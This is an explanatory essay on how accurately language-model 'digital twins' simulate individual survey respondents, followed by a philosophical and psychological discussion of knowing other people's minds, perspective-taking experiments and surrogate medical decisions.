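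Some researchers train models on experimental data instead of relying on what a general model has already learned. The best-known of these models is Centaur, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 trained on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) reports that Centaur predicts people who were not in its training data better than the original Llama does, and that it also works on new kinds of task. The Centaur team later found that the training that turns a model into an assistant makes it behave less like people in such experiments, just as it makes models worse at playing users in conversation. But digital twins that Peng and colleagues built on Centaur did worse than twins built on GPT-4.1, possibly because the underlying Llama model is older or because the format of the questions was unfamiliar.

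### Right averages, wrong effect

A simulated experiment can get the average answer right for the people it simulates in each condition and still get the causal effect wrong, because those people may differ between conditions. For example, a researcher might ask a model whether a shopper would buy a drink at €1, and then at €2. A real experiment would assign prices to shoppers at random, so both groups would contain a similar mix of people. But a model fills in whatever the prompt leaves out, and a price of €2 suggests a more upmarket shop with richer customers.

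Suppose 70% of well-off shoppers and 50% of others buy the drink at €1, and 60% and 20% buy it at €2. If half the customers are well off, doubling the price cuts the share who buy from 60% to 40%. But if the model assumes that 80% of shoppers who see the higher price are well off, it predicts that 52% will buy. That may be accurate for shops that already charge €2, since their customers may well be richer. But it underestimates the effect of the cheaper shop doubling its price, because it implies a fall of 8 points instead of 20.

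In the persona mixture formula, the price is part of the context c, so changing the price also changes how likely different people z are under the model. Gui and Toubia described this problem in a 2023 paper. Peng and colleagues found some evidence for it, as their twins' answers tracked people's answers less closely when different participants had seen different versions of a question. Describing the shopper and the shop in more detail should help, but only with the details that are included.

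### Two hours with an interviewer

Park and colleagues tried to describe people in enough detail to predict them individually. In the summer of 2024, an AI interviewed each of their 1,052 American participants for about two hours. It followed an existing script that began with the person's life story and later covered topics such as experiences of arrest. A language model chose the follow-up questions. The average participant said about 6,500 words.

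Participants then answered the core of the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes and circumstances. They also completed a personality questionnaire and played five economic games for real money. About two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview, and comparing the two sets of responses showed how consistent they were over time.

To simulate a participant, the researchers put the interview transcript into a language model's prompt and told the model to answer as that person would. Other versions received demographic facts, the person's answers to other survey questions, or the interview and survey together. The researchers removed 27 survey questions that closely resembled interview questions. The latest version of the paper, revised in late 2026, uses Claude Opus 5.5 and gives these results for the General Social Survey:

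| Basis for the prediction | Answers predicted correctly | As a share of people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
| The commonest answer to each question | 59.3% | 75% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and survey | 72.8% | 92% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

The last column divides each figure by 79.5%. It corresponds to the project's best-known result, from the first version of the paper, that simulations were 85% as accurate as people's own repeated answers. Reports of this figure differ because the paper was revised. Kinzinger and Hartmann cite an intermediate version that gave 83% for interviews alone and 86% for interviews and surveys together.

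It makes sense to compare a simulation with people's own consistency, since nobody should expect it to predict answers that people change within two weeks. But 85% is less impressive than it sounds, because guessing the most common answer to every question already scores 75%. A fairer scale would count that guessing score as zero. On that scale, simulations based on interviews get half of the way to people's own consistency, and simulations based on both interviews and surveys get two-thirds of the way.

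Much of the interview was unnecessary. When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Accuracy was 68.7% when they replaced the transcript with a bullet-point summary, so the model was mostly using what people said, not how they said it. People gave about one in ten of their survey answers outright in the interview, and there was some basis for inferring another four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no workplace supervisor.

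The personality results show why a correlation can be misleading. Predictions from simulations given only demographic facts correlated 0.73 with people's scores but were off by an average of 0.65 points on a five-point scale, no better than giving everyone the average score for each trait. Using both interviews and surveys reduced this error to 0.47, compared with an average difference of 0.30 when people retook the test themselves.

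In the economic games, simulations given interviews and surveys predicted people's choices about as well as simulations given only demographic facts, and neither did better than guessing the average choice. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express but not how they act when money is at stake.

Three of the researchers, including Park, later co-founded Simile, which sells simulations of human behaviour and raised $100 million in February 2026. The team collected the data and did the first analyses before the company existed, but made the revisions afterwards. The participants' consent terms do not allow Simile to use their interviews.

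### Nineteen new studies

Park and colleagues have not released their interviews, to protect participants' privacy, so other researchers cannot build twins from them. Most independent tests use *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), a public dataset of answers from 2,058 Americans. Each person answered more than 500 questions over four sessions, including 279 about personality and 85 testing cognitive ability. Twins built from these records predicted withheld answers with about 72% accuracy, which is 88% of the rate at which people gave the same answers when asked again.

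Peng and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the dataset, then gave digital twins a harder test. They invited the same people to 19 new studies on subjects such as privacy, luxury goods, hiring algorithms and misinformation, and 1,784 took part. GPT-4.1 received each participant's full record, about 128,000 characters, and answered the same questions.

The researchers measured accuracy by how close a twin's answer was to its person's. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 is off by one-sixth of the scale and scores 0.833. They also computed the correlation between twins' and people's answers to each question, which measures how well the twins' answers separate people who give high answers from those who give low ones.

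| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None (GPT-4.1's default answers) | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| The person's full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The full record raised accuracy by only 0.014 over no information, and the difference between the full record and 14 demographic facts could be due to chance. The correlation improved more but was still weak, at 0.2. Changing the model, its settings or the format of the record made little difference, and the highest correlation was 0.232.

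Accuracy and correlation can change independently. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with two people of similar background who rate how little control they feel they have, one at 2 and the other at 4. Twins with only demographic facts might answer 3 for both. Twins with full records might answer 3 and 5, which ranks the two people correctly but is still off by one point each time. A company that wants to know which customers are most likely to respond to an offer would prefer the second pair of twins, even though it predicts each person's answer no more accurately than the first.

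### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues trace the twins' errors to five distortions, and Park and colleagues later checked for similar ones in their own simulations.

| Distortion | In Peng and colleagues' twins | In Park and colleagues' simulations with interviews and surveys |
|---|---|---|
| Too little individuality | Answers varied less than people's on 154 of 164 measures | Answers varied 87% as much as people's, up from 70% with demographic facts |
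| Stereotyping | Answers were closer to those of demographic simulations than to people's own | Answers matched the person slightly more often than the stereotype |
| Uneven accuracy between groups | Twins did better for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate views | The gap by education fell from 6.9 points to 2.7 |
| Ideological bias | Twins were more favourable than people to both humanity and technology | Almost no lean to the left or right |
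| Excessive rationality | Twins knew too much and reasoned too well | Choices in economic games remained too rational |

The ideological bias extends beyond left and right. Compared with the people they represented, the twins were more trusting of others and more willing to pay taxes for healthcare. They also objected less to hiring algorithms and found targeted advertising less intrusive. A technology company that tested a new product on them might therefore wrongly conclude that the public would welcome it.

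Excessive rationality is a well-known problem in models trained on far more text than the people they simulate have read. The twins tended to answer every factual question correctly, and they were more likely than people to choose videos in order to influence later recommendations.

The twins' answers were closer to those of demographic simulations (an average difference of 13% of the scale) than to people's (25%), but this is weaker evidence of stereotyping than it first appears. People's own answers change from one occasion to the next, so even a perfect twin would differ somewhat from the person it simulates, while two simulations by the same model share tendencies that make their answers more alike. Park and colleagues' comparison is more informative. Their richer simulations agreed with the person 73% of the time and with a simulation given no personal information 64% of the time, whereas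 demographic simulations agreed more often with the uninformed simulation than with the person.

Experts cannot easily predict where twins will be wrong. Peng and colleagues asked 68 experts, mostly scholars and managers, to forecast the effects in five of the experiments. The average effect on people fell within the forecasts' margin of error in all five, but the average effect on twins did so in only two.

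### Olives and camping

Digital twins can match people's answers 88% as well as people match their own when asked again, and still barely distinguish one person from another. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) explains this by splitting each answer into three parts: the item mean, which is the average answer to the question; the part of the person's deviation from that mean that would recur if they were asked again; and the rest of the deviation, which is noise.

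In this invented example, three people rate how much they like olives and camping from 0 to 10.

| Person and question | Item mean | Stable deviation | Noise | Answer | Twin's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, olives | 6 | +3 | −1 | 8 | 9 |
| Ben, olives | 6 | −3 | +1 | 4 | 7 |
| Cleo, olives | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 7 |
| Anna, camping | 4 | −2 | +1 | 3 | 6 |
| Ben, camping | 4 | +3 | 0 | 7 | 6 |
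| Cleo, camping | 4 | −1 | −1 | 2 | 5 |

The twins correctly rank Anna as the keenest on olives and Cleo as the least keen on camping. But their answers are off by an average of 2 points, while guessing 6 for olives and 4 for camping for everyone would be off by only 1.7. The twins do worse because their answers are too high overall, and this outweighs what they get right about the differences between people.

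Ahn and colleagues found the same pattern in four real datasets. They put accuracy on a scale of 0 to 100 and also calculated how much of the variation in people's deviations the models' answers could explain.

| Data | Model's accuracy | Accuracy of always guessing the item mean | Variation in deviations explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 19 new studies | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500 | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
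| A US election survey from 2016 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| 40 social science studies | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

On Twin-2K-500, predicting the mean answer to each question for everyone reaches 93% of the consistency with which people repeat their own answers, and the simulated twins reach 89%. A method can therefore score in the high eighties with very little information about any particular person.

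Guessing the item mean can't replace simulation because it requires having already asked people the question, whereas the twins made their predictions without knowing the mean. The comparison shows only that a high accuracy score is no evidence that a twin has captured its person. The twins' predictions do contain some information specific to each person. When Ahn and colleagues reassigned each person's predictions to someone else in the same study, the variation explained fell from 4.4% to almost zero.

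### How much is there to predict?

If deviations were mostly noise, no method could do much better. Twin-2K-500 makes it possible to check, because participants answered some questions twice, usually about four weeks apart. If S is the stable part of a deviation and N is noise that differs independently each time, the correlation between the two sets of deviations is

Var(S) / (Var(S) + Var(N))

where Var is the variance, a measure of how widely something varies. Ahn and colleagues found a correlation of 0.612, so about 61% of the variation in deviations is stable. The twins explained 5.3%, less than a tenth of what a perfect predictor could.

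General habits, such as giving high answers to everything, account for only 6.4 of the 61.2 percentage points of stable variation. The other 54.8 points are specific to particular questions. Anna, for example, likes olives more than most people do and camping less. The model predicted about a tenth of this question-specific variation. People's own earlier answers to the same questions predicted 58% of it, and would have predicted more if those answers had not been noisy too.

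The records contained more information than the twins used. Ahn and colleagues also trained a ridge regression, a simple statistical method, to predict each answer from a weighted sum of other answers, with weights learned from other participants who had answered the same question. It explained 15.4% of the variation in deviations on Twin-2K-500, almost three times as much as the twins, and 9.0% on the new studies, about twice as much. Both figures are still far below 61%, so the records probably lack much of the information a model would need to reach it.

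The regression has an advantage over a twin because it is trained on real answers to each new question. To measure this advantage, Peng and colleagues trained another conventional method on different numbers of people. It needed answers from about 180 participants to match the twins' correlation, and about 75 to match their accuracy. On a question that nobody has answered yet, twins can therefore predict who will score high or low about as well as a method trained on a small survey.

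Training the model on people's answers made its answers vary about as much as people's do, without improving its predictions of individuals. For the new studies, the typical spread of its answers rose from 63% of the human spread to 93%. But the share of variation that the model could explain through question-specific deviations fell from 4.3% to 1.7%, meaning that less of the variation matched the right person.

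### Questions that suit a twin

Twins predict answers much better when their data are relevant to the question. On ten questions about support for particular policies, the model's recovery of question-specific deviations accounted for 13.4% of the variation. On 29 other questions, it accounted for only 0.4%, although people's deviations were nearly as stable. A record that includes someone's party, income and religion is quite useful for predicting their view of a tax, but of very little use for predicting whether an irrelevant number will sway their estimate of a price.

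Peng and colleagues also found higher correlations for cognitive skills, personality, conflict, helping others and attitudes to technology. Correlations were lower for political questions and for questions where people might want to give a socially acceptable answer. The political result seems to conflict with the success on policies, but the new political studies asked about less familiar things, such as what people think of someone who donates to both parties.

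The best results come from questions that resemble the data used to build the simulation. Kinzinger and Hartmann built twins of 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a survey that has followed households for 41 years, and tested them on 183 withheld questions from the survey. Among 60 combinations of model and method, the best accuracy was 78.8% and the best average correlation was 0.59, three times the figure in the 19 new studies. Kinzinger and Hartmann conclude that companies, which hold similar records of their customers, could build useful twins without a special survey. However, the twins may not do as well on questions about a completely new product.

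The General Social Survey results probably benefit in the same way. Park and colleagues' best simulations scored 13.5 points higher than guessing the most common answer, so twins can do better than a guess that ignores the person. But those simulations were given the person's answers to other questions in the same survey, and someone's views on one moral question are a good clue to their views on another. A conventional statistical method trained on other participants' answers did equally well with the survey data (72.6%).

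Personal data that have little to do with the question may not improve a simulation's answers. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave models people's Facebook posts and had them complete a personality questionnaire as those people. The posts did not consistently improve the answers, and more posts did not reliably reduce the errors. The models did best for people who scored near the middle on each trait, for whom a guess close to the average is nearly right anyway. They often failed to recognise very shy or very anxious people, whom a simulation would most need to get right.

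### Can twins reduce the number of people surveyed?

A polling firm might use twins to supplement real respondents instead of replacing them. Say it has twins of 10,000 people and can afford to survey 500 of them. If the twins of those 500 answer 5 points too high on average, the firm can subtract 5 points from the average of all 10,000 twins. The corrected estimate is sound even if the twins are poor, but its precision depends on how well they distinguish people. In the best case, 500 respondents give as much precision as

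500 / (1 − r²)

respondents would without twins, where r is the correlation between twins' and people's answers. With a correlation of 0.2, this comes to 521, which is hardly worth the trouble. With the German twins' 0.59, it comes to 767.

In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) define statistical substitutability as how far digital twins can reduce the number of human answers needed for a valid conclusion. They tested it on 12 behavioural studies reconstructed from Twin-2K-500. The twins could reproduce average effects but gave little information about which people differed from the average, so they did not reliably reduce the number of human respondents needed. When there were few human answers to correct the twins, the gains in precision were often unstable.

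Wang and colleagues then studied what Democrats and Republicans think the other side believes about them. This question should have suited the twins better because a person's party is directly relevant. Newer models and richer descriptions improved some measures, but again did not reliably reduce the number of people needed.

How realistic a twin is therefore doesn't determine whether it is useful for this purpose. If someone shuffled the twins' answers at random among participants in the same experimental condition, the averages and effects would stay the same, but the answers would no longer help to predict any one person's answers. Twins that always answered exactly 20 points too high would be unrealistic, but a handful of real answers would be enough to correct them perfectly.

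Simulated answers can reduce the amount of survey data needed for some kinds of research. Kinzinger and Hartmann cite a method that combines simulated and real choices between products, which reduced the data needed by 25 to 80% in two marketing studies. A firm can estimate its own reduction by surveying a sample of people and comparing their answers with their twins'. It has to do this for each new kind of question, because a correlation of 0.59 on household finances is weak evidence of how well the same twins will predict answers about hiring algorithms.

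## How do people know one another's minds, and how accurately?

Tom comes home, shuts the door hard and goes upstairs without a word. Sally, his wife of ten years, concludes that he is angry. She knows far more about him than a survey company knows about the people behind its digital twins, but she too has to infer his thoughts and feelings from what he says and does. Philosophers have long asked how she can know anything about his mind, and psychologists have measured how often people in her position are right.

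### Two doubts about Tom

Tom usually knows that he is angry without observing himself, and Sally can't know it that way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds*, some philosophers trace the problem of other minds to this asymmetry. The asymmetry remains even if Sally sometimes notices Tom's bad mood before he does.

Sally could never have that source. A historian might have lived earlier and watched the battle she writes about, but Sally could not have been Tom. As the British philosopher A. J. Ayer wrote in 1953, "it is not an accident that one is not someone else". Even if telepathy carried Tom's anger into Sally's mind, she would know directly that she felt angry, but not that Tom did. An older entry, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* (2005), adds that this rules out only direct knowledge, so Sally might still know about Tom's anger indirectly,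 as she knows about most things.

Sally can have two different doubts about Tom. She might wonder whether he is angry or just tired. She might also wonder whether he feels anything at all, or is a "zombie", the philosophers' term for a being that behaves like a person but has no inner life. Anita Avramides calls the everyday doubt "thin" and the radical one "thick". A proof that Tom has a mind would not explain why he slammed the door, and Sally can be good at reading his moods without being able to refute a sceptic. Until recently, philosophers worked mainly on the radical doubt and rarely asked whether their answers helped with the everyday one.

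Watching Tom for longer can't remove the radical doubt, because a zombie would do and say exactly the same things. Similarly, the dieter's behaviour didn't settle what she wanted, because all of it was consistent with her wanting nothing. In both cases, an observer has to assume something that the behaviour doesn't show.

### Arguing from one's own case

In 1865 the English philosopher John Stuart Mill proposed that we learn what other people feel by combining what we observe of them with our own experience. He noticed that when something happened to his body, he regularly had a feeling and then acted. If he burned his hand, it hurt and he cried out. In other people he could observe only the burn and the cry, but one followed the other just as regularly, so he concluded that they felt pain in between, as he did. Mill compared this with Newton's conclusion that the force holding the planets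 in orbit is the one that makes an apple fall. Newton had only to show that he needed no other force, without proving that no other was possible.

Critics objected that nobody can ever check Mill's conclusion. The philosophers Alec Hyslop and Frank Jackson replied that nobody can refute it either, so the two points cancel out. Being able to check a conclusion later also doesn't make today's evidence for it any stronger.

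The objection that Mill generalises from a single person is harder to answer. Someone who has seen inside one house in a large city, and found a piano there, would be rash to conclude that every house has one. Ayer replied that he had observed countless links between feelings and behaviour. But he had observed them all in himself, and visiting the same house every day for years would show only that its piano stays there, not whether the neighbours have one.

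A better reply is that one example can be enough if it reveals a cause. A chemist who has carefully measured the melting point of one pure sample expects other samples of the same substance to melt at the same temperature. Hyslop therefore argues that the inference should start from the brain. Similar causes have similar effects, so if certain states of Sally's brain cause her pains, similar states of Tom's brain should cause similar pains. Behaviour is a weaker starting point because similar effects can have different causes, as when a loudspeaker plays a recorded scream.

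This supports the belief that Tom has a mind like Sally's, but the support weakens as brains become less alike. It also gives her little evidence about the details of his mind. Their brains may be similar enough for both of them to feel pain, but she can't infer from that whether he would enjoy a year in Paris.

### Minds as the best explanation

Physicists believe in electrons, which they can't see, because electrons explain things they can see. Robert Pargetter argued in 1984 that people have the same kind of reason to believe in other minds. For example, Tom's anger explains why he slams the door, says nothing and later apologises. Pargetter considered some rival explanations and found them all implausible: that God moves other people like puppets, that only one person has mental states that cause behaviour, or that other people's mental states are nothing like one's own. The Stanford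 Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this form of argument as widely accepted today.

Unlike Mill's argument, this argument doesn't depend on similarity to oneself, so it can also support belief in the minds of other species, or of people who think and feel very differently. But it shows only that something in Tom does what anger does, such as making him slam doors. That state need not feel like Sally's anger, or like anything at all. Andrew Melnyk therefore argued in 1994 that people also have to draw on their own experience, and that a full answer to the problem may need several approaches. The two arguments seem stronger together, because Sally knows from her own experience what anger is like, and Tom's behaviour gives her a reason to attribute it to him.

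On this view, Sally can know as much about Tom's mind as she needs to explain what he does. If anger at her and anger at his boss would explain his behaviour that evening equally well, she doesn't yet know which it is, though his mood at the weekend may help her decide. A program has the same problem when two reward functions fit the same behaviour.

### Seeing that someone is angry

Mill and Pargetter both assume that people see only movements and infer the feelings behind them. The German philosopher Max Scheler rejected this in 1913, writing that we are directly acquainted with someone's joy in their laughter and their shame in their blushing.

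Fred Dretske defended a more modest version, in which Sally can see that Tom is angry without seeing his anger, just as someone can see that a metal rod is hot without seeing the heat. This counts as knowledge only if, in those conditions, Tom would not look angry to her unless he was. His wife may meet this requirement when a stranger would not. Dretske treated Tom's having a mind as something Sally takes for granted, not something she can see.

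John McDowell also wanted to answer the sceptic. He argues that people can sometimes see pain, not just grimaces, even though an actor's grimace can look exactly like a real one. On his account, a grimace either expresses pain or only appears to, and anyone who sees one that expresses pain can know that the person is in pain. If actors sometimes fool Sally, that shows only that her ability to recognise pain is fallible. But she can't always tell which kind of grimace she is looking at, so McDowell's argument does little to settle her everyday doubts.

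Dretske's requirement is more useful there because researchers can test how reliable appearances are. Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018), in *Perspective Mistaking*, gave volunteers several such tests. Without special instructions, people correctly identified happiness, sadness, anger or fear in an average of 18 to 20 out of 24 photographed faces. They distinguished genuine smiles from fake ones in 12 to 14 out of 20 videos, although the "genuine" smiles came from trained models who used the right muscles but may not have been happy. When they watched people answer questions and judged whether the answers were true, they were right 4.9 times out of 10, no better than chance. Perception might therefore explain how people know that someone is frightened, but not how they know that a stranger is lying.

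### What people say, and what their words mean

Sally could also ask Tom what is wrong. In 2015 the philosopher Anil Gomes suggested that testimony can be a basic source of knowledge about other minds, one that doesn't have to rest on any other source. Testimony can cover things that no facial expression reveals, such as Tom's opinion of the police. But Tom could be lying, or he could be a zombie that answers without having any experiences. Sally can learn from his answer only if she is entitled to trust him without first proving that he is sincere. Chatbot developers place similar trust in users who complain.

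Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that the sceptic's doubts began with a confused picture of pain as a private object that only its owner can inspect. On this picture, Sally learned what "pain" means by attending to her own. But if nobody else could have grounds to correct her use of the word, whatever seemed right to her would be right, and Wittgenstein argued that it would then make no sense to talk of "right" at all. She would also struggle to apply the word to Tom, because she would have to imagine a pain she doesn't feel on the model of one she does. Saying that Tom has the same thing she has doesn't help. Wittgenstein compared this to explaining "five o'clock on the sun" by saying that it is the same time there as it is here when it is five o'clock.

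Wittgenstein's followers concluded that behaviour such as crying out is a *criterion* of pain. Recognising it is part of knowing what the word "pain" means, so it is more than a symptom that happens to accompany pain, though it doesn't strictly prove that someone is in pain. They disagree about how much certainty this gives. Crispin Wright holds that Sally may reasonably say that Tom is in pain if he meets the criteria and she knows of nothing that counts against it, such as that he is rehearsing a play. Wright admits that she could still be wrong. McDowell holds that if Tom is only acting, he hasn't met the criteria, so if he does meet them, he must be in pain.

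Charles Chihara and Jerry Fodor replied in 1965 that a child might learn the word "pain" from other people and still be learning a kind of theory, in which pain is an unseen cause of behaviour. We can also understand a word that applies to nothing, such as "unicorn". Wittgenstein's argument is therefore more convincing as an objection to Mill's starting point, that we learn what feelings are from our own case, than as a proof that Tom is not a zombie. Sally also can't use it to work out whether Tom slammed the door in anger or lost his grip on it.

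None of these answers has persuaded most philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. But all except the sceptic's allow Sally to know, or at least reasonably believe, a good deal about Tom.

### A theory, or a simulation?

Researchers also study how people work out what others think, whether or not this gives them knowledge. On one account, called theory-theory, people apply a theory that they may never have put into words. It includes rules such as "people look for things where they think they left them". Sally combines these rules with what she knows about Tom to predict what he will do.

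Researchers test whether children understand that people act on beliefs by asking them about someone whose belief is false. For example, Vicki puts her violin in a blue container and goes out, and her sister moves it to a red one. A child who understands this will expect Vicki to look in the blue container. In 1983 Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner reported that children aged four to six could pass such a test but three-year-olds could not. Some psychologists concluded that children revise their theory of how minds work as they grow up, and others that an inborn mechanism matures. A 2005 study then found signs that infants of 15 months already understand false beliefs, so three-year-olds may fail because of the test's design.

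Robert Gordon, Jane Heal and Alvin Goldman proposed instead that people use their own minds to simulate other people's. To predict what Tom will conclude from a bank statement, Sally can imagine reading it as Tom and see what she concludes. She needs no theory of how people reason, because she does the reasoning herself. Gordon insists that she should imagine being Tom in Tom's situation, rather than ask what she herself would do in it.

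Supporters of simulation welcomed the discovery of mirror neurons, brain cells that are active both when someone performs an action and when they watch another person perform it. Shaun Gallagher and Dan Zahavi suggest that these cells prepare the watcher to respond rather than simulate the action. They think people often understand one another by interacting, without much theory or simulation. Many researchers now combine the accounts, and some argue that the method people use depends on the situation and on how similar the other person is to them.

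When Sally simulates Tom's mind, she may fail to set aside something that she knows or likes, and so attribute it to Tom. This characteristic error of simulation is called projection. Eyal and colleagues gave adults the violin story in four experiments. Participants' average estimates of the chance that Vicki would look first in the red container ranged from 21% to 39%, although only they and the sister knew that the violin was there. Asking participants to put themselves in Vicki's shoes lowered these averages to between 17% and 30%. Projection may not fully explain these estimates, because the sister also rearranged the containers, and some participants may have expected Vicki to return to the same spot.

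### Imagining and asking

The psychologist William Ickes developed a way to measure how well people read thoughts as they occur, an ability he called *empathic accuracy*. He filmed people in conversation, then had them watch the recording and write down what they had been thinking or feeling at particular moments. Other people watched the same video and tried to guess what each person had written. Eyal and colleagues cite Ickes's work among studies in which people judge others' mental states significantly better than chance but far from perfectly. Ickes treated people's own reports as the correct answers, so his method relies on people knowing their own minds.

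Popular advice for understanding other people better is to put yourself in their shoes. Eyal and colleagues described some of their tests to 336 people, and 68% predicted that taking the other person's perspective would make participants more accurate. The researchers expected the same. They then ran 25 experiments. In each one, they told some participants to take the other person's perspective and gave others no such instruction.

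In the first 15 experiments, participants judged strangers' faces, postures, smiles and lies. In the next nine, they mostly predicted how a partner, or a stranger they had just met, would rate things such as activities, films, jokes and opinions. Participants who took the other person's perspective tried harder, but over all 25 experiments they were slightly less accurate, by 0.23 standard deviations. Results varied between experiments, and perspective-taking reduced accuracy in one experiment with fake smiles but increased it in another. So the evidence that perspective-taking reduces accuracy is weaker than the evidence that it doesn't reliably help.

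Perspective-taking can reduce projection and still make people less accurate, because assuming that others agree with you is often a good guess. Suppose Sally and Tom agree on seven out of ten yes-or-no questions. If Sally predicts that Tom will agree with her on all ten, she will get seven right. If imagining his perspective leads her to change four of those predictions at random, she will get only 5.4 right on average. In a 1987 study by Stephen Hoch, married couples would have predicted each other's preferences more accurately if they had assumed that their partner agreed with them.

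The experiments also show that partners know little about some of each other's opinions. In one, people used a seven-point scale to predict how strongly their partner and a stranger agreed with 21 statements, such as "I have somewhat old-fashioned tastes and habits". Random guessing would get three exactly right. Without special instructions, people got 3.4 right for strangers and 4.6 for partners, but thought they had got 8 and 13 right. Requiring an exact match is strict, but participants estimated their own scores by the same standard.

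In the last experiment, 104 couples took a similar test with 20 statements. Some participants first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life from the partner's point of view. Others spent five minutes asking their partner about either all or half of the statements.

| What participants did first | Exactly right, out of 20 | Number they thought were right | Average error, in points |
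|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 4.9 | 12.6 | 1.46 |
| Imagined their partner's day | 4.0 | 13.5 | 1.71 |
| Asked about the odd-numbered statements | 6.4 | 13.5 | 1.21 |
| Asked about the even-numbered statements | 7.4 | 14.5 | 1.15 |
| Asked about all the statements | 8.6 | 14.8 | 0.88 |

Asking helped, as one would expect, though people still had to turn what their partner said into a number. More surprisingly, they didn't seem to notice how much it had helped. Those who asked about everything got more than twice as many answers right as those who imagined their partner's day, but rated their confidence about the same.

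Asking helped only with the statements that couples discussed. Eyal and colleagues had chosen largely unrelated statements, so someone's view of the police gave little clue to whether they wanted to live in Paris. Where opinions are more closely connected, a few questions should reveal more. Partners' own answers were also more alike in couples who discussed all the statements than in couples who had no special instructions, so asking may have changed some opinions as well as revealing them.

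Taking someone's perspective may still help people who would otherwise not think about the other person at all. These experiments didn't test that, because participants without special instructions were already trying to predict another person. A simulation can also work well when it starts from the right information. Eyal and colleagues describe a 2017 study by Zhou, Majka and Epley, in which participants guessed how someone had reacted emotionally to a series of images. Those who saw the images themselves were much more accurate than those who saw a video of the person's face, but people greatly overestimated how well they could read faces. A later review, *Through a looking glass darkly*, still recommends asking the person as the most widely effective method.

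### Choosing for a patient who can't answer

Sometimes it is impossible to ask a person what they want. If Tom is in a coma, most American states direct his doctors to a *surrogate*, usually a close relative or someone he chose in advance. The surrogate is supposed to make the decision Tom would have made.

*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) summarises a review of 16 studies involving 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Patients said which treatments they would want in imagined situations, and surrogates separately predicted their answers. One question was whether doctors should try to restart the patient's heart if it stopped after a stroke had left the patient in a coma, on a breathing machine and with little chance of waking. Overall, surrogates predicted correctly about 68% of the time. Surrogates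 chosen by patients did no better than those assigned by law, and several studies found that doctors did worse than surrogates.

Shalowitz and colleagues then tested a crude rule based on surveys of the American public. The rule predicts that patients will want life-saving treatment if the treatment gives them at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and will otherwise refuse it. Where they could apply it, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates 78.4%. These were mostly easier cases, which is probably why surrogates did better than 68%.

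The rule uses no information about the individual patient, and neither does guessing the average answer to a survey question, yet both are hard to beat. But the rule is always wrong about someone who would want to be kept alive in a permanent coma. A daughter who knows her father's religious beliefs might be right about him, even if surrogates as a group lose as much accuracy in other cases as they gain from such knowledge. We can't tell from the equal scores whether this happens.

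*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* used imagined strokes to test how well surrogates could predict patients' treatment choices in 200 patient-surrogate pairs. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, surrogates were right 96% of the time. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so predicting "yes" for everyone would have been right 97.5% of the time. Surrogates identified only one of the five patients who would have refused. Across four such choices, Cohen's kappa ranged from −0.02 to 0.18, so agreement between surrogates and patients was close to chance.

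It is less clear whether discussing treatment in advance helps. Shalowitz and colleagues concluded that it did not make surrogates more accurate. *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, cites research in which such discussions only made surrogates less likely to say that they didn't know, which suggests that they became more confident but not more accurate. But *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a review in which the median rate of agreement was 71%, includes two studies from the 1990s that found a benefit. In one, surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were considerably more accurate. In the other, surrogates did better after listening to the patient talk about their values with a researcher. The experiment with couples suggests a possible explanation. A surrogate deciding about breathing machines may be helped by having discussed them specifically, but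 not by a general conversation about not wanting to suffer.

Some surrogates may also aim for something other than what the patient would have chosen. According to *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*, one study found that 78% of surrogates gave more weight to the patient's well-being than to the patient's preferences. A wife who does this may know what her husband would have chosen and still choose something else. Projection also affects surrogates' decisions. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that people thought they should respect their partner's wishes but could not entirely set aside their own. It suggests that some errors come from differences in how much risk the two partners would accept.

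All these accuracy figures come from comparing surrogates' predictions with answers that patients gave while they could still speak for themselves. Nobody can ask an unconscious patient whether those answers still hold, and someone who had never thought about being in a coma may not have had a definite wish that a surrogate could predict.

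## Is there always a fact about what a person wants?

If an unconscious patient never had a definite wish about being put on a breathing machine, no evidence would reveal one. Some philosophers think that facts about what a person wants can be missing in everyday life too.

### A man without an umbrella

A man who leaves home without an umbrella may want to stay dry and expect sun, or he may expect rain and like getting wet.

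Suppose a man leaves his umbrella at home. Let the inconvenience of carrying it be 1 unit, the unpleasantness of getting wet be h units, and his estimate of the chance of rain be p. If he chooses sensibly, he leaves the umbrella at home whenever p × h is less than 1. He might think rain unlikely and hate getting wet (0.1 × 5 = 0.5), expect rain and enjoy it (0.9 × −5 = −4.5), or expect rain and hardly mind it (0.9 × 1 = 0.9). An observer can infer from his choice only that p × h is below 1, so the observer has to assume something about his beliefs to infer his desires.

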